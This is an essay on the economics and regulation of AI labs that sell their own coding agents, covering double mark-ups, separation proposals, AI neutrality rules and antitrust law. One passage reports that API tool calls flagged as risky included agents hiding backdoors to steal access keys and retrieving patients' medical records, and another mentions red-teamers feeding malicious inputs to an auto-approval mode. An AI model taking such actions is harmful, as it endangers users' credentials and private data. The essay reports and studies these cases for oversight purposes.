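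Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units of a coding product at price *p*, and neither the model nor the product costs anything to supply. A single company that makes both earns *p*(100 − *p*), which is highest at a price of 50, where it sells 50 units and earns 2,500.

Now split the company in two. The lab charges the builder *w* for each unit, and the builder chooses the price that maximises its own profit:

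$$(p - w)(100 - p)$$

The best price for the builder is (100 + *w*)/2, at which it sells (100 − *w*)/2 units. The lab can work this out in advance, so it chooses *w* to maximise its own income:

$$w \times \frac{100 - w}{2}$$

The lab's best price is again 50. The builder pays that, charges 75 and sells 25 units. The lab makes 1,250 and the builder makes 625, for a total of 1,875. Both companies have acted sensibly, but when the builder raises its price, it ignores the 50 the lab loses on each lost sale. A single company would take that loss into account. Customers are also worse off, because they buy half as many units and pay 50% more for each.

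The example assumes that neither company has a competitor, that the lab can charge only by the unit, and that the product is equally good either way. Competition between builders removes much of the problem. If four builders buy from the same lab, and each decides how much to sell given what the others are selling, the price falls to 60. As the number of builders grows, it approaches 50, the price a single owner would charge.

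A better contract can achieve this even with one builder. The lab could charge the builder a fixed fee of 1,500 and nothing per unit. The builder would then set a price of 50, earn 2,500 and keep 1,000 after the fee. Both companies would be better off than when the lab charged 50 a unit. If running the model cost something, the lab would charge that cost per unit and take its profit through the fee.

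| Arrangement | Price to customer | Units sold | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company makes model and product | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Lab and one builder, charge per unit | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| Lab and four competing builders, charge per unit | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Lab and one builder, fixed fee | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

The real market is very different from the second row, because developers can choose among several coding products and a builder such as Cursor could offer models from several labs. But the lab's mark-up is probably large. Amodei describes the margins on running models as very high, and in his hypothetical example $1 billion of running costs supports $4 billion of revenue. He expects three or four big labs to survive, which he thinks is too few for competition to drive their margins to zero. Integration could still lower prices for some customers, though by less than in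 the table. The calculation also leaves out what an integrated lab might do to the builders that still depend on it.

### Watching agents in real work

Anthropic also presents its product as a way to learn how its agents behave outside the laboratory. According to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, notes on an interview with the head of the product, the company studies a model's safety by examining its internal workings, testing it in artificial situations, and observing it in real use. As models become more capable, the first two methods miss more. According to the notes, Anthropic used Claude Code internally for four to five months before release specifically to study its safety in real work.

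This differs from Amodei's account, in which the aim was faster research, though both could be true. The dates roughly agree if the notes mean five months of internal use before the general release. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* dates that release to 22 May 2025, three months after the first public version, so internal use would have started around the turn of the year. Even if staff were the main test subjects for safety, outside customers were also using the product for the last three of those five months.

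A lab can learn more about how people use coding agents from its own product than from its API. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's researchers could follow a whole Claude Code session and link it to the same user's earlier ones. They found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, people seem to stop checking every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic could not measure how experienced its API users were, because it had no reliable way to tell which requests belonged to the same session.

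A lab can also fix some problems faster in its own product. Cowork is Anthropic's version of Claude Code for people who don't program. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* that Anthropic added protection against deletion after a Cowork user accidentally removed some files. If the same thing happened in another company's product, Anthropic could train its next model to be more careful, but it would have to ask that company to add the safeguard.

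One objection is that a lab could learn enough by monitoring its API. The API serves thousands of customers, while Claude Code is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Anthropic had a model rate the risk of 998,481 tool calls from the API, about half of them for software engineering. The riskiest groups included calls that hid backdoors for stealing access keys, moved reactive chemicals around a laboratory and retrieved patients' medical records. A company that watched only its own coding agent would probably have seen few calls of the last two kinds.

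Anthropic was less certain about each case it saw through the API, though. It suspects that many of the apparent thefts were tests, and it could not tell whether the financial trades its models ordered took place or whether a person later checked an agent's work. Builders could supply some of this information by labelling the requests in each session and reporting accidents, and a lab could make that a condition of access. Safety is a good reason for a lab to have some product in real use, but a weaker reason to compete for the whole market, because better reporting from builders would provide much of the same information.

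The other objection is that a lab competing for customers may release its agents too soon. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work makes this harder to bear. The bar Wu describes for new features is based on how many people use them and whether they come back. An unsafe feature could pass easily, since people might well keep using an agent that saves them time but occasionally does something dangerous.

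Wu says that Anthropic also hired several outside testers to try malicious inputs on auto mode, the feature that lets Claude Code act with fewer requests for approval. A lab that sold only API access would also face pressure to release new models before its rivals. A coding product adds more competition for the same developers, but none of these accounts identifies a release that a lab moved up because of it. The objection is plausible, and comparing how long labs test their own products with how long they test models for outside builders would help to settle it.

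### Faster AI research

Labs hope their coding agents will help them build better models, which will then make better coding agents. Fast Company suggests this may matter more to them than revenue, because they believe it could lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in every area. In February, Amodei estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and expected it to keep growing.

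These figures are much smaller than some of the claims about coding alone. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that used Codex to write every line of an internal product over five months. The team estimates that this took a tenth as long as writing the code by hand would have. But the work that agents don't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go, which is known as Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a sixth of the time in a research project and agents do it ten times as fast, the project takes 5/6 + 1/60, or 85%, of the original time, so it goes about 18% faster. Even if agents wrote the code instantly, the project would go only 20% faster until they could also do more of the planning, experiments and analysis.

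Patel was sceptical. He cited a study from the previous year in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although the tools had slowed them down by about 20%. He also asked why the lab with the best coding model had not built a clear lead over its rivals. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable and had only recently become large enough to matter.

Later evidence supports him on how much work agents do, though the evidence on research is weaker. Wu told Willison in July that an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that works in a company's chat channels, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. Another agent does all the reviewing for the less critical parts of the code. Kilpatrick sees clear gains in how fast Google builds products, but describes the signs in model development as early. He says people still decide when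 to start the largest training runs, because each one uses so much computing power.

People who want AI development to slow down have reason for alarm if a loop of this kind succeeds. Revenue from coding products pays for more training, and the agents speed up the research that the training depends on. Governments and safety researchers would have less time to respond to each new model. Amodei shares some of this concern. He told Patel that society could adapt to powerful AI over a hundred years, but that "this is happening all so fast". In the same interview, he called removing the obstacles to closing the loop one of Anthropic's biggest priorities. Labs can use the same agents for safety research, but that would offset the problem only if safety work sped up at least as much as work on capabilities.

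Banning labs from selling coding products would have a limited effect on the pace of AI research, because labs could still use their agents internally. Anthropic was using Claude Code for its own research before the product had any customers. A ban might slow a lab down by cutting off revenue and outside feedback, but its rivals would also lose access to its product. Amodei says that Anthropic worries about competitors using its tools and cannot entirely prevent it. A ban could therefore leave the lab with the best coding agent further ahead of the others. Slowing AI research would require rules about how labs use agents internally, whether or not they also sell them.

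## The case for separating model makers from application builders

The main argument for separating labs from application builders is that labs compete with their own customers. Suppose a small company buys an Anthropic model through the API and sells a coding agent that competes with Claude Code. Anthropic sets the company's largest cost, decides when the company gets each new model, and processes its users' requests. Anthropic also earns more if those users switch to Claude Code.

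*Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) lists ways a lab could exploit its position as both supplier and competitor. It could charge outside developers more than its own product team, give favoured applications features that others can't use, or refuse to supply a competitor. It could also copy successful products. For example, Anthropic could see from its API traffic that a small company's coding agent had started testing its fixes in a browser, and that the company's usage doubled soon afterwards. Even if Anthropic's terms rule out using this information, the small company has no practical way to check that Anthropic complies.

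The possibility that a lab will copy or squeeze a successful product may be enough to keep competitors out. Suppose a new coding product costs $10 million to build and has a one-in-five chance of becoming worth $100 million. Its expected value is $20 million, so investors should fund it. But if they see a 60% chance that a lab would copy or squeeze the product once it succeeded, leaving it worth only $10 million, the expected value falls to 0.2 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10), or $9.2 million. That is less than the cost of building it, so investors would not fund it, even though the lab has done nothing wrong. Venture capitalists call the area around a dominant company where this happens a "kill zone".

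### Railways, banks and platforms

Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, makes the legal argument for separation. Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, was writing about Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple. She argues that a company that controls infrastructure its competitors need has the incentive and the ability to favour its own goods, and that whether it does so is "secondary". She wants to revive structural separation, a rule that the owner of an essential input may not compete in the market that depends on it. This rule is easier to enforce than a ban on unfair treatment, because a regulator has to check only who owns what, not the reason for every price and delay.

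Her oldest example is the American railways. By 1900, six companies owned 90% of the country's anthracite, a hard coal, and railways controlled the market. The railways would not give independent mines enough wagons. Congress had already outlawed such favouritism, but it continued. In 1906 Congress passed the "commodities clause", which barred railways from carrying goods they had mined, made or owned.

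The railways found ways around the ban on carrying their own goods. In 1909 the Supreme Court allowed a railway to carry coal from its own mines as long as it sold the coal before the journey began. One railway sold its coal to a nominally separate company that shared its directors and office building. The Court ruled against that arrangement in 1915, and in a 1920 case it demanded "entire independence" between a railway and a coal company. Some critics still doubted that the law had worked, because railways continued to dominate the coal business. A lab could try the same thing by moving its coding agent into a subsidiary run by the same people.

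US law also keeps banks out of most other businesses. Khan gives the example of a bank that owns a copper company. The bank could refuse loans to competing copper companies, or lend to their customers only if they buy its copper. Congress required this separation in the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, but the act covered only groups with two or more banks. By 1970 the six largest US banks had each set up a holding company with a single bank, and Congress had to extend the law to cover them.

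These precedents concern companies that others could hardly avoid, and Khan would limit separation to dominant platforms whose customers lack good substitutes. Probably no lab meets that standard. Unlike a mine, which cannot move to another railway's line, a coding product can send its next request to a different lab's model, as Grok Build does. The builder is less free to switch if its customers insist on one model. But that dependence can end when another lab releases a better model, so a rule based on it would need frequent review.

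### What a "Glass-Steagall for AI" would separate

In March 2026 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, published a plan for a "Glass-Steagall for AI". The name comes from the 1933 US law that separated commercial banks from investment banks and forced J. P. Morgan & Co. to split in two. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) calls on Congress to have a similar law ready in case AI investment collapses.

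The law would separate software from hardware. A company that develops AI models, or software that uses them, could not own data centres, cloud services, energy supplies, or businesses that design or make chips, but it could still rent computing power from other companies. Models and applications both count as software, so one company could own both, and Anthropic could keep Claude Code. OpenAI could keep Codex, but it would have to leave its data-centre ventures and sell its stakes in the chip company AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Alphabet would have to give up Google Cloud and its chip business.

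Under Ramzanali's plan, SpaceX would have to undo its merger with xAI or abandon its planned data centres in space. Ramzanali wrote this before SpaceX bought Cursor. The plan would have allowed Cursor to merge with a lab, but the merged company would have had to rent its computing power.

The plan addresses the risk that a failure in the market for models or hardware will spread to the other, rather than the danger facing small builders. Chip and cloud companies invest in labs, which spend the money on chips and cloud services, so speculation about models drives up demand for hardware. Ramzanali also mentions separating chips, cloud services, models and applications from one another, but thinks that splitting models from applications "may be too difficult" at present, because those markets are still changing and products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, which run on their owners' models,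 are central to innovation in them. For models, Ramzanali recommends non-discrimination rules instead. Sitaraman and Narechania also argue for separation mainly at the cloud layer.

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* comes closer to proposing a true split. Its examples of structural separation include barring foundation-model companies from "other markets related to AI". But it doesn't define those markets, and coding agents are hard to classify under any definition.

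### Independent builders as "agent labs"

Independent builders may also have commercial advantages. *The Agent Labs Thesis*, an essay in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calls them "agent labs" because they mainly research and sell agents, while model labs mainly research and sell models. Its examples include the coding-agent makers Cursor and Cognition.

Agent labs can choose among all the leading models, and customers will pay them to keep track of which one suits which task. They also have more reason to invest in their harnesses. Model labs prefer simple harnesses, the essay argues, because they expect the next model to make elaborate ones unnecessary. Agent labs will rewrite theirs every few months to get the improvement now. Agent labs also focus more on the cost of completing a task successfully, though Latent Space calls this a weaker point because model labs care about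 efficiency too.

The shipping bug from the first section shows why builders should consider cost and success rate together. One attempt cost $3.50. If 80% of attempts succeed and the developer retries the failures, a finished fix costs $3.50 / 0.8, or $4.38 on average. If a builder redesigns its harness to send 15,000 tokens with each call instead of 25,000, an attempt costs $2.30. The redesign lowers the average cost of a finished fix as long as the success rate stays above about 53%.

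If the success rate stays at 80%, the saving is $1.50 per finished fix. A builder that charges by the fix keeps all of it, and the lab that sells the tokens loses the same amount in revenue. Latent Space expects agent labs to move towards this kind of pricing, or towards fees of perhaps $2,000 a month for an agent that replaces some human work. It contrasts both with the $20 subscriptions that model labs sell, which customers use to the limit.

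### Do labs profit from wasted tokens?

This difference in incentives has led to the stronger claim that labs have less reason than independent builders to make their coding agents economical. Floyd, a technology commentator, credits this claim to Adam Elkassas, a developer who works with both Claude Code and Cursor, and rightly treats it as a hypothesis.

The argument that labs gain from wasteful agents is strongest when customers pay by the token. Under a flat subscription, the lab has the opposite incentive because it pays for every unnecessary token. Even a lab that charges by the token may want to avoid waste when computing power is scarce, since it could sell that capacity to someone else. A wasteful agent may also drive customers away. The earlier report that Claude Code uses about three times as many tokens as Codex on identical tasks doesn't show whether lab ownership leads to waste,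 because labs make both agents and the two run on different models.

For a better comparison, Floyd proposes running the same model on the same tasks in its maker's harness and in an independent one, and measuring success, tokens, delay and cost. The result should be stated as cost per finished task, because a harness that uses twice as many tokens might be using them to check its work. The test would also need several labs and builders. Otherwise, any difference might only reflect one team's greater skill.

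Even a consistent gap would not show that labs waste tokens for profit. A better test could be whether a lab's harness uses tokens more sparingly for subscribers than for customers who pay by the token. The security company Endor Labs has run part of Floyd's test. Tunguz reports in *Aftermarket Harnesses* that the company tried an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model in their makers' harnesses and in Cursor's, and that both produced more correct results in Cursor's. The scores don't account for cost, so they don't test whether labs waste tokens.

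The agent labs thesis has had mixed results since the essay appeared. The essay put Cursor's value at $29 billion and Cognition's at $10 billion when Claude Code and Codex were already on sale, which suggests that investors did not see coding as a kill zone, though there is no count of the start-ups they declined to fund. But the essay also predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would concentrate on serving other companies' applications, with Claude Code and Codex among a few exceptions, and those two became the leading coding products. Cursor, the essay's most highly valued example, trained its own models and then sold itself to a lab.

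### What separation would cost

A separated lab could still train its models in an outside company's product, as the earlier example of Fireworks and Cursor shows. It would be harder for two companies to work out day to day whether a fault lies in the harness or the model, as Google's teams did with Antigravity's browser control. They would have to agree on who fixes each fault and who pays, and share code and customer records that both want to protect.

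A lab and a separate application builder could solve much of this with an exclusive partnership, but then the lab would have a reason to favour its partner. The Supreme Court faced this problem with the railways, which could use exclusive contracts to get around the commodities clause's limits on ownership. A separation rule for labs would also have to restrict such contracts, including some that make joint design worthwhile.

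Khan accepts that separation has drawbacks. It can bring back the double mark-up described in the previous section, and a platform owner that cannot sell applications may invest less in the platform itself. She expects outside companies to make up for this with more radical inventions, though she says this will vary by industry. The evidence from coding is mixed so far, since a start-up built Cursor but a lab built the product that overtook it.

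Labs would also lose revenue. Suppose Anthropic had to sell Claude Code, and the new owner paid Anthropic 60% of sales to use its models. If Claude Code's sales were $15.1 billion a year, as estimated in August, Anthropic would lose about $6 billion, or 9% of its total revenue in July. It would receive the sale price, which could pay for a lot of training. The greater risk is that the new owner would switch to cheaper models, as an independent company should be free to do.

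OpenAI could lose far more, because a general rule against labs owning applications would cover ChatGPT as well as Codex. Ramzanali cites forecasts that OpenAI will spend more cash than it takes in until 2030. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1906 by exempting timber from the commodities clause, because some railways had laid their tracks solely to carry it and would otherwise have gone bankrupt. Lawmakers could separate only coding products, or give labs several years to sell them. But every exemption would leave some builders competing with their supplier.

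### Where the model ends

Suppose a law let labs sell models through an API but banned them from selling coding agents. In the simplest API, the customer sends text about a bug and the model returns text. A more capable API also runs the project's tests on the lab's servers and gives the model the results. A third takes the whole project and returns a finished fix, which makes it a coding agent without a user interface, even though it is sold as an API.

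Labs already run agents on their own servers. *Shifts in Coding Agent Form Factors Are All Fighting for the Exact Same Thing*, an analysis of the market, dates the hosted version of Codex to May 2025 and the hosted version of Claude Code to October 2025. It also notes that OpenAI uses the same harness for its terminal program, editor extension, web version and desktop app. Banning the desktop app would therefore barely change the agent.

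A law that listed which jobs belong to the harness would soon be out of date, because new models can do jobs that the harness used to do. Composer 2 learned to write its own summaries, and Floyd reports that Anthropic removed a planning step from its harness when a new model no longer needed it. Letting labs sell to software developers but not to the public wouldn't help either, because software developers are the buyers of coding agents.

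US regulators have struggled to draw this kind of line before. When telephone companies began to offer computing services, the Federal Communications Commission tried to separate communications from data processing. That proved unworkable, so the commission instead distinguished basic transmission from "enhanced" services. Khan regards such revisions as normal and suggests reviewing any new separation every two or three years. Coding products change faster than that; Claude Code became the market leader about a year after its first release.

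Khan also suggests asking whether customers want to choose the two parts separately, a test that a US court used when it considered whether Microsoft's browser was a separate product from Windows. Many developers want to choose their model and coding product separately, since Grok Build advertises that choice. The answer is less clear for a web search or a test server inside the API. The Bank Holding Company Act offers one way to handle such cases. It let the Federal Reserve approve activities "closely related" to banking, though the Fed rarely did so. A regulator with similar powers could let labs run tests on their servers but stop them from selling finished fixes. It would need enough technical staff to keep up with the labs, and some of its decisions would still look arbitrary.

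### DeepSeek builds a harness

A lab is free to stay out of applications, as DeepSeek did in coding until 2026. It sold access to its models and left others to build the harness. Developers could use DeepSeek models inside Claude Code and Codex. In May 2026, DeepSeek advertised for an "Agent Harness Product Manager". It released DeepSeek Harness on 13 August and a desktop version on 29 September, according to *DeepSeek Harness*, a profile by Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents.

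*Shifts in Coding Agent Form Factors* infers that DeepSeek wanted information it could not get from API calls, such as which edits developers accepted. The article acknowledges that DeepSeek has not said this. The motive is plausible, although API traffic already reveals failed tests and angry replies. The harness keeps a detailed log of everything the model receives, which DeepSeek promotes as a way for developers to inspect and replay their agents' work. The code is public, so outsiders can check what the harness sends back to DeepSeek.

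Selling more of its models' output is an equally plausible motive. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) cites DeepSeek figures showing that daily users rose from 271,000 in the last week of September to 1.54 million in the week to 4 November. They used about 92 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 60 million each. That is enough for about 190 of the shipping fixes, so a lot of these users must be leaving agents to run for long periods. The user count includes people doing work other than coding and only covers those who connect to DeepSeek's own servers. All of them are potential API customers, and DeepSeek reached them with a free product.

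DeepSeek has entered the coding agent market without shutting out its competitors. DeepSeek Harness also runs Claude, GPT and other companies' models, and its licence lets anyone reuse the code. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door to Modular, Unbundled AI* (2026) presents the harness as an alternative to tightly integrated products. A small company that builds coding agents might gain more from the free code than it loses by competing with DeepSeek.

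A separation rule that banned DeepSeek Harness would deprive builders of a free tool. Exempting free software would avoid this, but Anthropic could then get around the rule by giving Claude Code away and charging only for the model.

Voluntary separation has not lasted well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all launched coding agents between February 2025 and May 2026, and other Chinese labs had their own harnesses before DeepSeek did. A lab that doesn't sell a coding agent gives up sales and information that its competitors collect, and it can change its mind if those losses grow too large. A builder that relies on a lab staying out of the market should get that commitment written into a contract.

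A law could remove this pressure by binding all the labs in its jurisdiction at once, but it would not bind labs elsewhere. If the United States separated its own labs from their coding agents, American developers could still download DeepSeek's harness and run it with DeepSeek's models, unless the law also restricted foreign products and open-source code.

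## The case for equal-supply rules instead of separation

An equal-supply rule would let Anthropic keep Claude Code but require it to supply its models to competing coding products on the same terms as to its own. Labs could not discriminate unreasonably among similar customers, including their own products, in access, price, speed or quality. Advocates call this AI neutrality, after Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026), which includes sample text for a federal law. The Vanderbilt group that published the paper in January later proposed a "Glass-Steagall for AI".

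An equal-supply rule avoids some of the problems with separation. A regulator would have to decide whether outside builders can buy what the Claude Code team gets, not whether an API that runs tests is a model or an application. DeepSeek could keep giving away its harness. But the regulator would have to judge how labs behave, a task that Khan wanted regulators to avoid and that went badly with the railways.

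### Why advocates expect discrimination

A lab can favour products that it owns or has invested in. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that this gives OpenAI a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal start-ups, and that no current law stops it from doing so. Besides refusing supply or giving builders worse service, a lab could make customers buy a second product to get the model, or forbid them to use other companies' models.

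*AI Neutrality* cites Anthropic's decisions to cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up, and to block xAI's use of its models through Cursor, but most of its other evidence comes from other markets. The Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve its partner, a model developer. Microsoft was for several years the only cloud company on which OpenAI could develop its models. These examples show that suppliers in the AI industry favour their partners, but not how often labs disadvantage builders in this way.

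One objection is that no lab stays ahead long enough to abuse its lead. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can still do lasting damage. Suppose a coding product loses access to the leading model, and a tenth of its remaining customers leave each month. If another lab takes six months to catch up, nearly half the customers will have left by then.

In its March 2026 commentary *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?*, Brookings is less worried about any single refusal, because the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all improved sharply at coding. A builder that lost one could use another, or a cheap open model from China. The danger would be greater if all three labs refused to supply the same kind of product. Brookings still supports a neutrality rule because it doesn't want to rely on such refusals failing.

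The rule is inspired by net neutrality, which the legal scholar Tim Wu proposed in 2003 to stop broadband companies favouring some internet traffic over the rest. Ramzanali and Rajan trace the same principle through railways and telephone networks back to the inns of fourteenth-century England. The comparison with broadband is imperfect because carrying another email costs almost nothing, while a long coding task can use several dollars' worth of computing power, so a lab is more likely to have a legitimate reason to ration its service.

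The proposal therefore allows a lab to sell faster or more reliable service at a higher price. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, a shorter version of the proposal, explains that the lab could not discriminate among customers who buy the same tier. A lab could get around that rule by creating a tier that only its own product is big enough to use. The full proposal would also forbid tiers that cause unreasonable discrimination, but a court or regulator would have to decide which tiers do.

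### The draft law

The general rule, which borrows its language from the Communications Act of 1934 governing telephone companies, bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers". The ban covers charges, including discounts and free trials, and practices such as speed, usage limits, reliability and access to model versions. It applies to customers that the lab owns, works with or has invested in, and to those that have invested in the lab. For instance, Amazon owns part of Anthropic, but Anthropic could not give Amazon's coding tools better service for that reason.

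Claude Code doesn't fit this wording well because it is a product inside Anthropic, not a company that buys from Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore argue that Claude Code isn't a customer. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly mean to include a lab's own uses, but Congress would have to make that explicit.

The draft then bans labs from giving companies connected to them priority when computing power is scarce, charging customers for switching to another model or using several, and using private information from an outside application to compete with that application. Labs also could not make access conditional on a customer accepting any of these practices.

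The law also bans offering model access in a bundle with a product "not required for the provision of" the model. This seems far too broad. A subscription that includes both a Claude model and Claude Code is such a bundle, since Anthropic can supply the model without the coding agent. Read literally, the clause would ban the integrated products that the rest of the law allows. Congress could fix this by banning only bundles that customers are forced to take.

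Labs would also have to publish their prices, including discounts, and their policies on refusing service and prioritising customers. A small builder could then see whether a larger one pays less. But the labs could also see what each other charges, which can make it easier to keep prices high in a market with three big sellers.

Under the exceptions, a lab would not have to serve companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on US sanctions or security lists, and it could still comply with other laws and court orders. The last exception, which Ramzanali and Rajan intend to leave labs free to act against fraud, crime and security incidents, has a drafting error. The text provides that nothing in the law requires a lab to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". That releases the lab from a duty but does not permit it to turn a fraudster away, so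 the lab would have to argue under the general rule that its refusal was reasonable.

The draft has no minimum size for a lab, and its definition of a foundation model is broad enough to include a spam filter. An earlier bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have covered only platforms the government had designated. A similar threshold would spare small companies a lot of paperwork.

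Enforcement is the largest gap. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that Congress could give the job to the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or a new agency, and could let states and private companies sue. Any enforcer will need evidence that builders can't collect alone. A builder whose requests take half a second longer than usual cannot tell whether Claude Code's requests slowed down too. The draft requires labs to publish their policies but not their performance. A regulator could send identical requests through the lab's product and through an outside builder's account at random times, then publish the delays and error rates.

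### The price a lab charges itself

Anthropic can follow an equal-price rule and still undercut every outside builder. Suppose it charges every coding product, including Claude Code, $3.50 in tokens for the shipping fix, and running the model costs it $1. An outside builder that sells the fix for $3 loses 50 cents. Claude Code can also sell it for $3 and record a loss of 50 cents, but its $3.50 payment stays inside Anthropic, so the company as a whole makes $2.

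Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. To prevent it, a regulator would check whether Claude Code's price covers the published API price of the tokens it uses, plus the product's other costs. If it doesn't, Anthropic would have to raise the price of Claude Code or lower the price of its API. The choice matters a lot to customers because a higher price for Claude Code would bring back some of the double mark-up that integration can remove.

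Subscriptions complicate the check. Someone who pays $20 a month and fixes ten such bugs has used $35 of tokens at API prices, while someone who fixes two has used $7. The regulator would have to look at the average subscriber's usage, which only the lab knows.

### Keeping customers' data from competing teams

According to the March Brookings commentary, banning labs from selling applications "makes no sense" because labs bring skills and resources that benefit customers, especially in coding. The commentary gives no further argument, though Google's work on Antigravity is some support. In a second Brookings commentary, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, published in May, Ramzanali and former FCC chairman Wheeler (2026) also accept that labs can build applications. They object to labs using control of a model to limit what competing applications can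 do.

They would also stop labs from building copycat products with data that customers generate or that labs gather by watching customers. Equal prices alone would not prevent this. The ban in *AI Neutrality* on using private information already covers much of it.

The usual way to carry out such a ban is a data firewall, which keeps one part of a company from seeing information held by another. In the previous section's example, a small company's usage doubled after its agent began testing its fixes in a browser. Anthropic's billing, repair and abuse teams would still need to see some of that company's traffic, but the people who plan Claude Code would have no access. The system would log every search of the company's records so that an outside auditor could check who had looked. Amazon similarly promised the European Commission in 2022 that it would not use private data about independent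 sellers in its own retail business.

A firewall would not stop every leak. Senior managers see which customers are growing and can guess why without opening a log. Safety staff have to read some traffic, as Anthropic's study of nearly a million API tool calls shows, and anyone who moves from that team to Claude Code takes that knowledge with them. Training is even harder to control, because if a builder's contract lets the lab train on its traffic, the next model may get better at that builder's speciality, which would help Claude Code as well as every other customer. The draft bans using the information "for the purpose of competing with that app", but a lab would say its purpose was to improve the model.

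A firewall also can't stop a lab from installing a competitor's product and copying what it sees. Any other company can do the same, so this gives the lab no special advantage.

### Why US antitrust law rarely helps

US law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it has a monopoly. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*. A 1996 law required Verizon to let competitors use its local telephone network. A customer of one competitor, AT&T, sued Verizon for filling competitors' orders late or not at all. The Court held that this did not break antitrust law, regardless of Verizon's duties under the 1996 law. It reasoned that companies will invest less in valuable infrastructure if they have to share it, that courts are bad at setting prices and terms, and that making competitors deal with each other can help them collude.

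The Court left room for an exception, based on a 1985 case about skiing in Aspen. The owner of three of the town's four ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, a smaller competitor, and refused to sell that competitor lift tickets even at full price. The joint ticket had been voluntary and profitable, and the larger company apparently ended it to damage the smaller one. In *Trinko*, the Court put that case at or near the limit of antitrust liability.

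A lab that cuts off a builder after years of profitable supply looks more like the Aspen company than like Verizon, which had never chosen to share its network. The builder would still have to prove that the lab has monopoly power, or is close to getting it. That would be difficult because Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic gets 40% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The lab could also defend itself by showing a business reason for the cutoff, such as a shortage of computing power. Brookings concludes that a neutrality rule would need a new law, and doubts that the current Congress will pass one.

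The FTC could try to write a rule itself, though Ramzanali and Rajan expect lawsuits if it does. The FCC's net neutrality rules are a discouraging precedent. The FCC adopted them in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and brought them back in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025.

The best-known AI drafts in Congress this year concern safety, not access for competitors. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports on a June House proposal by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft. Both would override state AI laws, which could stop states from passing neutrality rules of their own. States can sometimes act when Congress doesn't, as California did in 2018 when it passed a net neutrality law that a federal appeals court later refused to block.

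The House draft might still allow state neutrality laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A neutrality law would regulate the sale of access, not development, but labs would probably challenge it.

### What EU law covers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already imposes many of the duties that neutrality advocates want. It applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. Gatekeepers may not, for example, use their business customers' private data to compete with those customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler think the DMA's rules against self-preferencing and discriminatory access fit the problems in AI well.

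However, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) doesn't apply to most labs. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, lists seven gatekeepers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. Google's parent company is listed for services such as Search and Android, but not for selling access to Gemini. The DMA covers only certain kinds of service, and the think tank ICLE points out that a new AI company can stay outside those categories however important it becomes. The Commission decided not to revise the law for now.

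The Commission is considering whether to designate some AI services as "virtual assistants", which are on the list. That category would fit ChatGPT much better than it would fit an API. Even if the Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI's duties would concern the assistant and might not help a company that buys access to OpenAI's models for its own coding product.

On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated its first cloud services, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, and gave them six months to comply. Both sell access to labs' models, so the decision may make it easier for developers to choose among the software they offer. But the duties fall on Amazon and Microsoft, not the labs. Kirkwood (2026) notes in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that few of the DMA's articles were written with cloud services in mind. Those that clearly apply help customers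 switch software and move their data.

The EU's Data Act has a similar limit. It makes cloud companies remove obstacles for customers who want to move to a competitor. When OpenAI announced it would stop supplying Cursor, Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Europe's switching rules don't protect customers whose provider drops them.

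General EU competition law is more promising. It forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The Commission's new guidelines on such abuses, announced in *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026), cover refusal to supply and margin squeezes. They also cover joint dominance by several companies, which might matter in a market with three large labs. A company can defend itself by showing that its conduct was objectively necessary or brought consumers benefits that outweigh the harm.

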